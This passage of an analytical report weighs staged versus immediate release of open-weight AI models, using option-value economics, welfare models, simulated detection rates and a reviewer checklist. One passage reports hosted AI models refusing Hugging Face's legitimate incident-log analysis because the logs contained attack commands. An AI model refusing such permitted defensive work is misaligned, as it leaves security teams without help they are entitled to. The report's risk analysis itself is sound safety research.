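where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the planner gets by learning and then choosing, and the second is what they get by choosing on today's averages. The difference is never negative. In the weight-release example, the first term is 0.8 and the second is 0, so the option value is 0.8, the same as the value of perfect information. Fisher describes option value as a value of information that depends on not having developed the land yet. Likewise, a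 developer who has already published the weights can still learn that the model is dangerous, but can't use that knowledge to withhold it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of an $800 factory that would make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86.

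If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build now, because the revenue it would lose by waiting would exceed the benefit of knowing the price. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when delay is costly or the firm has little time, for example because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

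According to the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Releasing weights is always irreversible and usually involves uncertainty. There is an opportunity to learn more only if the developer is collecting evidence that could change its decision, so Moonshot's 11-day interval before publishing Kimi K3's weights had almost no option value.

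*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, cites a similar warning that a series of decisions works as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, a limited possible loss, and a meaningful decision still to make. Publishing a smaller model's weights as a first stage can fail to limit the loss, because the developer can't withdraw those weights either.

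### Learning by waiting and learning by releasing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that sometimes people can learn only by developing some of it. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down. If drilling is the only way to learn, the case for some development is stronger, and how much stronger depends on how much development it takes to get the information.

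*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives an example in which a firm can learn a project's cost by starting it but not by waiting. The project will pay $2.80 when complete, and its first phase costs $1. There is a 50% chance that the first phase completes the project and a 50% chance that it needs another $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like a bad investment. But a firm that pays for the first phase and abandons the project if it needs the second makes −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40 on average.

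In Pindyck's other example, the firm learns by waiting. A project pays $3.20 and costs $3 now. Next year it will cost $2 or $4, with equal chances. Investing now makes $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls makes 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60 on average.

A developer deciding whether to release weights openly faces both situations. It can run adversarial studies without public access, but to learn what people will attempt, it must let some of them use the model. A hosted stage is like Pindyck's first phase because the developer can stop after it.

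A developer that waits and keeps its model private may learn from its rivals' releases, but it learns nothing about its own users. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly points out that companies keep their options open by waiting but gain no experience of their own.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* weighs the sunk cost of a regulation against the "sunk benefits" of preventing environmental damage. A hospital that loses patient data because it lacked a defensive tool can't restore its patients' privacy when the weights come out six months later. The developer should count such losses in the cost of delay, just as it counts lasting harm from release.

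### Commey's model of who has to wait

Delay doesn't affect everyone equally, but so far its cost has been a single number. Commey's welfare model separates sophisticated attackers, casual attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders.

Commey assumes that when a developer restricts a model, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Each rate is the sum of the rates for several routes, including theft, buying access through intermediaries, copying a hosted model by training on its answers, and using a foreign release. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

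The time that a group can expect to have the capability, with later years counting for less, is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35. This gives attackers 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86. Because A always rises with λ, restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

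That advantage alone doesn't mean the developer should publish. Releasing the weights adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, then after one year release adds 50% of q for defenders and 39% for sophisticated attackers. But if λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers. Even when λ is higher for attackers, release can add more for them if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

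To compare policies, Commey adds up each year's benefits, subtracts that year's harm, discounts the result, and then subtracts a one-off loss for damage that nobody can reverse:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit, H the yearly harm and I the one-off loss. H includes harm from casual misuse, and it grows disproportionately as the gap between what attackers and defenders can do widens.

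In a simpler version of the model, publishing can be better than controlled access above some substitution rate, because restriction achieves less the faster attackers find substitutes. But if casual misuse or the irreversible loss is severe enough, controlled access stays better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find another AI model.

### The defender-first window

One of Commey's four policies gives selected defenders the model first and publishes it later. The head start works only if the defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

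μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, if both have unlimited time. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

The earlier example, in which a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, uses 0.5 for μ and 4 for λ_S. The fraction is then 0.5/4.5, or about 11%, so a longer window would hardly help. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a three-month window about 42%.

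The formula leaves out some ways a window can fail. It assumes that the defenders' fixes work, that no defender leaks the model, and that one typical defender can represent them all.

### What the policy shares mean

With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranked first, slightly ahead of publishing the weights immediately with default safeguards. Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

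Commey then varied 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy performed best in each. The table also shows the results for wider input ranges.

| Policy | Best in the main set | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

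The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose to illustrate the arguments, and nobody has shown that they are equally likely. The shares are therefore not probabilities, and it would be wrong to cite the 43.6% as a 44% chance that immediate publication is right for a particular model.

The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was the best option in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest. The rate at which attackers substitute another model made less difference, with controlled access best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. People debating how quickly foreign governments can find another model may therefore be overlooking the bigger question of how many casual attackers would use this one.

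### Adding learning to the model

In Commey's model, the developer commits to a policy and a date at the start and learns nothing between stages. It receives no warnings and can't revise its estimate of danger or cancel the release, so the defender-first window always ends in publication. The model can therefore help a developer judge a window meant to give defenders time, but it can't help judge whether a stage meant to gather evidence is worth the delay.

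*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who first chooses between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a controlled setting. After a trial, the regulator uses what it learned to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

Adding this to Commey's model would require separate safe and dangerous versions of the AI model, with different levels of misuse and irreversible loss. It would also require a probability of warning that rises with the length of the stage, a choice to publish or withhold the weights when the stage ends, and a term for the harm done during the stage.

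The earlier example of a developer whose model has a 20% chance of being dangerous shows how these parts interact. Suppose that a safe release loses 30% of its remaining value every six months. If the model is dangerous, its misuse has the same chance of becoming visible each month, with a median time of three months. Until then, the hosted model does 0.1 units of harm a month.

| Length of stage | Value of a safe release by then | Chance of a warning if dangerous | Worth of the stage |
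|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.84 | 50% | −0.04 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 9 months | 0.59 | 88% | 0.17 |
| 12 months | 0.49 | 94% | 0.20 |
| 18 months | 0.34 | 98% | 0.16 |
| 24 months | 0.24 | over 99% | 0.10 |

The three-month stage is worse than no stage because it exposes people to some harm, and even if no problems appear, the chance of danger is still too high for the developer to publish the weights. After about a year, further delay loses more value than the extra evidence adds. The best stage would be longer if delay lost less value. This is often the case when the developer already offers hosted access, because most users can then use the model and delay withholds only the additional value of having the weights.

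### The case that staging delays the wrong people

If a developer withholds a model's weights for six months, a foreign intelligence agency might wait only a few weeks, because it has many other ways to obtain a comparable model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has few alternatives and might wait the full six months.

This argument is most persuasive when a hostile state already has a substitute. Withholding the weights then takes nothing away from that state but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. In this case, Commey's model favours publication if

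Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

where the terms on the left are the yearly changes in general benefit, in harm that defenders prevent, and in casual misuse, and ΔI is the added one-off loss. If the left side comes to 4 units a year and ρ is 0.35, publication wins unless the added one-off loss is more than about 11 units.

Hosted access can be inadequate for defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After an AI agent broke into part of its systems, the company tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

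Commey notes that nobody has measured how often hosted services refuse such requests. The case also only partly supports the argument against staging, because Hugging Face needed some capable open-weight model and one was already available. Delaying the release of a different model's weights would have made little difference. A developer could also let identified incident responders bypass the refusals during a hosted stage.

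Price matters to small firms as well. According to Commey, AISI estimated in July 2026 that running a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. These estimates use advertised prices and exclude staff time. Both a small security firm and an attacker could run many more tests at the lowest price.

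*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restriction can push people towards unsupervised channels, such as smuggled hardware or providers abroad, and would also hurt countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites research that found cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised processors that AI models use. In many other countries, the practical choice is between a small open model on local machines and sending data to a foreign company.

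Most of Gomes's evidence concerns lasting restrictions, particularly on chips, and may not apply to a delay of a few months. Gomes also expects less activity to move out of sight when people have an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, and a low-priced hosted stage would be one. The objection therefore applies much more to a developer that keeps its model private than to one that opens a hosted service to almost everyone and delays only the download.

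Developers may also misjudge the harm of delay because of how they make money. A company that sells hosted access keeps its subscribers while it withholds the weights, so the harm falls on other people, who can't download the model. Commey notes that a company can also publish too early, to win users or undercut a competitor, and leave strangers to suffer the harm from misuse.

### The case that delay buys protection and knowledge

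Defenders usually have more to do than attackers. They have to find a flaw, write and test a patch, ship it, and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. *The Oracle's Gambit* models this race and finds that giving both sides a better AI model at the same time increases attacks and hardly helps defenders. The AI model speeds up most of the work on both sides but doesn't make people install patches any sooner.

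In a simulation based on Claude Mythos Preview, giving defenders the model before the public reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release, when the head start was 24 weeks, the best length found. There is some real-world evidence that defenders can use such a window. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release, reportedly about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model.

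The 168-day figure is much less certain than the general argument. The best window was only 84 days when the simulation had one software flaw instead of two. Its length also depends on the cost of delay, which nobody has measured. The estimates of how quickly each side works came from GPT-5.1 playing five kinds of security expert.

*The Oracle's Gambit* differs most from Commey's model in assuming that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes and can't find a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rate, sophisticated attackers would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. The two models therefore disagree more about how long a head start lasts than about whether it helps.

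Delay can also give everyone time to learn about risks, although economists disagree about how this should affect the pace. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it is best to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because regulators discover the harms sooner.

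Gans's argument is stronger when people can reverse the adoption, so it supports early hosted access more than early publication of the weights. A developer could follow both papers by quickly opening a monitored service to many people, then waiting longer to release the weights. The argument for waiting fails if nobody is studying how people use the service or putting protections in place.

### Measurements that would decide between them

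The disagreement depends largely on facts that developers could measure. Commey lists six still-unmeasured quantities, most of which appear in this table. The table also includes the detection rate, which is not on Commey's list because Commey's model does not include learning.

| Measurement | Favours earlier publication | Favours a longer stage |
|---|---|---|
| Time sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute | Weeks | A year or more |
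| Time small defenders need to find one | Much longer than attackers | About the same, or less |
| Time from defenders' access to installed protection | Longer than attackers need for a substitute | Shorter than attackers need |
| Casual attackers who would act only if the weights were public | Few | Many |
| Legitimate defensive work that the hosted service blocks | A lot, with slow exceptions | Little, with quick exceptions |
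| Extra protection that wide public use would produce | A lot | Little |
| Chance each month that monitors or studies would reveal danger | Low | High |

A low detection rate favours earlier publication only for a developer who would publish without a stage. Otherwise it favours withholding the weights.

The hospital developer could start by comparing how soon hospitals install fixes with how soon attackers could get an adequate substitute for the model. It could ask 20 hospitals to record when they got access to the model, when they had a tested fix, and when they installed it. Every month, a red team could attempt the same break-in with the best weights then available for download, to find out when an adequate public substitute appeared. Attackers may find a private substitute sooner, so the red team's date is the latest they are likely to have one.

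Suppose the median hospital installs its fix in two months and attackers take a median of six months to find a substitute. Commey's formula then gives a six-month window about a 70% chance of protecting a typical hospital in time. If installation takes a median of 12 months, the chance is only about 22%, and no window, however long, could raise it above 33%. In that case, paying for technicians to install fixes would probably do more good than extending the delay.

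To measure blocked work, the developer could have security teams submit real incident records to the hosted service and track how many requests are refused, how long exceptions take, and how often a hospital can't legally send the data at all. It could also ask small firms and researchers which projects they have postponed until they can download the weights. A researcher who needs to inspect the model's internals may be losing months of work, while a firm that only wants cheaper text summaries may already have a good alternative.

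Casual misuse will be the hardest to measure before release. The developer can count blocked attempts on the hosted service and look at what happened after rivals published similar weights, but neither shows how many people would use this model at home. Because that number had a large effect on Commey's results, the developer should calculate the value of the stage with both a low and a high estimate of it.

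## Testing the whole plan before the first stage

A developer can set sensible criteria for every stage and still have a plan that lets through too many dangerous models or stops too many safe ones. It can check for this by calculating how the stages would work together before it runs any of them.

Researchers do this for adaptive clinical trials, in which they change something partway through, such as the number of patients, under rules they set beforehand. If they resize a trial in response to early results and then analyse it in the ordinary way, they can more than double the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international body of drug regulators and companies, explains how to check for this by simulation. A computer simulates the trial thousands of times with a drug that does nothing,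 and the researchers count how often they would conclude that it works.

### How often the plan gets it wrong

A staged release can go wrong in two ways. The developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model (a wrongful release) or stop the release of a safe one (a wrongful halt).

Suppose the developer of the invented 70-billion-parameter model plans three stages: an adversarial study, hosted fine-tuning, and weights for vetted recipients. It estimates that they would detect a dangerous model 70%, 50% and 40% of the time, and it will publish only if none of them gives a warning. If the stages miss dangers independently, a dangerous model passes all three with probability

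0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9%.

Each stage also has a 4% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of a wrongful halt is

1 − 0.96³ = 0.115, or 11.5%.

If 200 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the developer publishes 18 of the dangerous ones and 708 of the 800 safe ones. The probability that a published model is dangerous is 18/726, or 2.5%, well below the 10% release threshold in the earlier example.

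A second check of each alarm would reduce wrongful halts but could increase wrongful releases. If the check clears three-quarters of false alarms, wrongful halts fall to about 3%. If it also clears one real alarm in ten, wrongful releases rise from 9% to 13%.

This plan is simple enough to work out by hand. Simulation is useful when a stage can run longer than planned or when one result changes the next test. For each imaginary model, a program randomly sets whether the model is dangerous and what each stage finds, then applies the written criteria. With 10,000 dangerous models, it can estimate the rate of wrongful releases to within about one percentage point. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they can't correct a bad guess about how likely each stage is to detect danger.

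### Shared blind spots

The 9% figure depends on the stages missing dangers independently, which they probably won't. All three might concentrate on break-ins through hospital computers when the real danger is fraudulent phone calls to hospital staff. Or the misuse might depend on a tool released only after the last stage, as DreamBooth came out after Stable Diffusion.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail in the same circumstances. The paper covers methods of making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to release stages.

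Suppose that, if the hospital model is dangerous, there is a 20% chance that all three stages are blind to the misuse that matters. The chance of a wrongful release is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.272, or about 27%.

(The formula leaves out the few of these models that a false alarm would stop by luck.) Adding more stages with the same blind spot can never bring the figure below 20%. The table compares two additions to the plan, each with a 4% false-alarm rate. One is a second red team that is good at finding break-ins but shares the blind spot. The other is a stage in which 20 hospitals report every security incident, whatever the method. It detects only 30% of dangerous models, but that rate is the same for models in the other stages' blind spot.

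| Plan | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages | 27% | 12% |
| Three stages and a second red team (70% detection) | 22% | 15% |
| Three stages and hospital reports (30% detection) | 19% | 15% |

The weaker instrument prevents more wrongful releases because it catches some models that every other stage misses. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard if it fails in different circumstances from the others. The hospital reports could also run alongside hosted fine-tuning, so they wouldn't lengthen the plan.

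Stages that use different AI models may still fail in similar ways. A developer might use one model to attack the network, another to search the logs and a third to grade the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and a majority vote among five gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent programs. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

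The 20% is the hardest number in the plan to estimate. One method is to collect ten past cases of AI misuse and check whether any of the planned instruments would have detected each one. If all the instruments would have missed two of the cases, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56%. The estimate is also probably too low, because the past cases available to collect are ones that somebody discovered.

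The developer can also pay outsiders to look for gaps in its plan. Makers of aircraft and medical devices often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that their product is safe enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a safety case may leave out important threats, and that reviewers can read it alongside a "risk case" written by independent experts. For the hospital model, the developer could ask people who investigate hospital crime to describe the most likely attack that its plan would miss.

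### The plan in one table

The table sets out the three stages before the developer adds the hospital reports. They take 26 weeks if nothing goes wrong.

| | Adversarial study | Hosted fine-tuning | Weights for vetted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can skilled testers take over a simulated hospital network with a fine-tuned version? | Do people try to build tools for hospital break-ins, and do the tools work? | What can outsiders do when they control the files? |
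| Instrument | 60 attempts by an outside red team | Training logs, tests of tuned models, and 20 planted cases | Attacks by five laboratories, each using its own methods |
| Duration | 6 weeks | At least 13 weeks, with a review at 20 | 7 weeks |
| Halt criterion | More than three successes | Two investigators confirm that a group used a tuned model in a real attempt | One laboratory reaches patient records and another repeats the attack |
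| Proceed criterion | The team succeeds with a model known to be dangerous | Monitors find at least 12 planted cases | All five laboratories report and account for every copy |
| Decision-maker | A safety director outside the release team | An independent committee of three | The same committee |
| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, but testers keep what they learned | It can close the service, but users keep the outputs | Only if nobody leaks the files |

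After the third stage, the committee decides whether to publish, which nobody can undo.

The detection rates should follow from the criteria. By the earlier calculation, the red-team limit stops about 86% of models with a 10% success rate. It also stops about 3% of those with a 2% rate, which is close to the assumed false-alarm rate. The developer then allows a one-in-five chance that the team misses the best attack, which lowers detection to about 70%. For hosted fine-tuning, a 50% detection rate is right if misuse takes a median of 13 weeks to become visible and the monitors would eventually detect all of it, though the second condition is optimistic.

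Results from one version of a model may not apply to the next. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to re-test the affected parts whenever they materially change the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. If the developer retrains the hospital model to fix a flaw that the red team found, the 60 attempts have to start again.

### Two histories on paper

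The FDA guideline also calls for worked examples of single simulated trials, because averages don't show people what they would have to decide along the way. The developer can do the same by inventing a few release histories and asking the committee to decide what it would do in each.

In a clear history, the red team succeeds in one of 60 attempts and the developer opens hosted fine-tuning. In week nine, the monitors notice a group training the model on login records stolen from a hospital. Two investigators confirm that the group then used the tuned model against the hospital. The committee cancels the next stage, and the developer closes the service. Nobody outside the company has the weights. Even this easy case can show that the plan is missing a detail, such as who warns the hospital that night.

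The second history is ambiguous. The red team succeeds in three of 60 attempts, exactly the limit. During hosted fine-tuning, the monitors find 11 of the 20 planted cases, one too few. One investigator believes that a suspicious customer was attacking a hospital, and the other thinks the customer was a student. The halt criterion requires both investigators to agree, so it isn't met, and the proceed criterion isn't met either. The developer improves the monitoring, plants 20 new cases and finds 15 of them. A third investigator decides that the customer was a student. The five laboratories then find nothing alarming.

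The model has now met every criterion, but it probably shouldn't be published. A dangerous model with a 10% success rate would produce exactly three successes in 60 attempts about 8% of the time, and a safe one with a 2% rate would do so about 9% of the time. The red team's result therefore counts as a pass but is almost no evidence of whether the model is dangerous. The evidence from the other two stages, allowing for the shared blind spot, lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 10.7%, which is still above the threshold.

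The developer can fix two problems before the first stage begins. It can name the third investigator, so that nobody chooses one after hearing the argument. It can also require the committee to recalculate the probability of danger from the actual counts before publishing, instead of relying only on a list of passes.

### Which assumption the decision depends on

With all the planned values, including the 20% chance of a shared blind spot, a model that passes all three stages has a 7.1% chance of being dangerous. The table shows the effect of making one assumption worse at a time.

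| Assumption | Planned value | Worse value | Chance of danger after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by the adversarial study | 70% | 40% | 8.9% |
| Detection during hosted fine-tuning | 50% | 20% | 8.2% |
| Detection by vetted recipients | 40% | 10% | 8.0% |
| False alarms at each stage | 4% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Shared blind spot | 20% | 40% | 11.4% |
| Danger before the first stage | 20% | 30% | 11.6% |

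The developer could be badly wrong about any one stage and still make the same choice. Among the assumptions about the plan itself, only the probability of the shared blind spot changes the decision, once it passes about 33%. The ten past cases can't rule out a probability that high. The decision also changes if the starting estimate passes about 27%.

However, changing one assumption at a time can hide a problem. If all three detection rates fall to their worse values together, the chance of danger after three passes is 13.4%. All three estimates could easily be too high if the same optimistic person made them. The FDA guideline calls for scenarios that cover the whole plausible range, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for hosted models.

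Delay narrows the margin further. If a six-month delay reduces the value of a safe release by 30%, as in the earlier example, the release threshold falls to 7.2%. A model that passes all three stages is then less than 0.1 percentage points below it. On a scale where publishing a safe model today is worth 1, the whole plan is worth about 0.01, so six months of work would leave the developer hardly better off than withholding the model.

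Adding the hospital reports raises the plan's worth to about 0.13 and lowers the chance of danger after every stage is passed to 5.3%. If there is a 40% chance that the original stages share a blind spot, the chance of danger is 8.6%, which is still below the original 10% threshold but not below the lower one. The developer should therefore pay for the hospital reports before paying for a longer hosted stage or a bigger red team.

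A plan that is acceptable for one model may be less so for a series. With the original three stages, there is a 5.4% chance that any given model is both dangerous and published. If the developer uses the plan for five models and the errors are independent, the chance of publishing at least one dangerous model is about 24%.

### Evidence that the developer could stop

All these calculations assume that the developer follows its own criteria. A reviewer can't see what the developer would have done after a bad result, but its past behaviour is some evidence.

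Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights to strengthen protections first, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai missed its announced date for the weights and released them on 28 August. The model card gives a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners tested the model before access widened.

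Missing a public deadline is embarrassing, so the delay is reasonable evidence that Z.ai could keep the files private and was willing to wait. It is much weaker evidence that the company would have cancelled the release, because the delay lasted only two weeks and the framework's account doesn't mention any result that would have kept the weights closed.

A longer record would be more informative. If one in five of its models is dangerous, the developer of the hospital model should expect its three-stage plan to halt about 24% of all its models, counting false alarms. The chance of releasing ten models without a halt would be only about 7%. A developer that has done so may have safer models than it assumed, or it may be ignoring its criteria.

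The developer can also rehearse a halt. The committee orders a stop on a day the release team doesn't know in advance, and someone times how long it takes to close the fine-tuning service and cancel the scheduled upload. A rehearsal can expose problems before a real halt, such as a hosting partner that already has the files and permission to publish them at midnight.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

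1. Does the plan name the harm, the people it would affect and the substitutes that attackers and defenders already have?
2. Did the developer calculate the chances of a wrongful release and a wrongful halt before the first stage, and can you reproduce them?
3. Which detection rates did it measure, and which did it guess?
4. What misuse would every instrument miss, and did anyone outside the company look for it?
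5. Can you see the actual counts, including failed tests, repeated tests and missing data?
6. Has the model, the available tools or the best substitute changed since the tests?
7. If the plan gave defenders a head start, when did they install working protection? Commey points out that without such records, nobody can distinguish a head start from privileged access that protected no one.
8. Who could have stopped the release, and did the developer rehearse it?
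9. Has the developer ever cancelled or postponed a release because of its own evidence, and what did that cost it?
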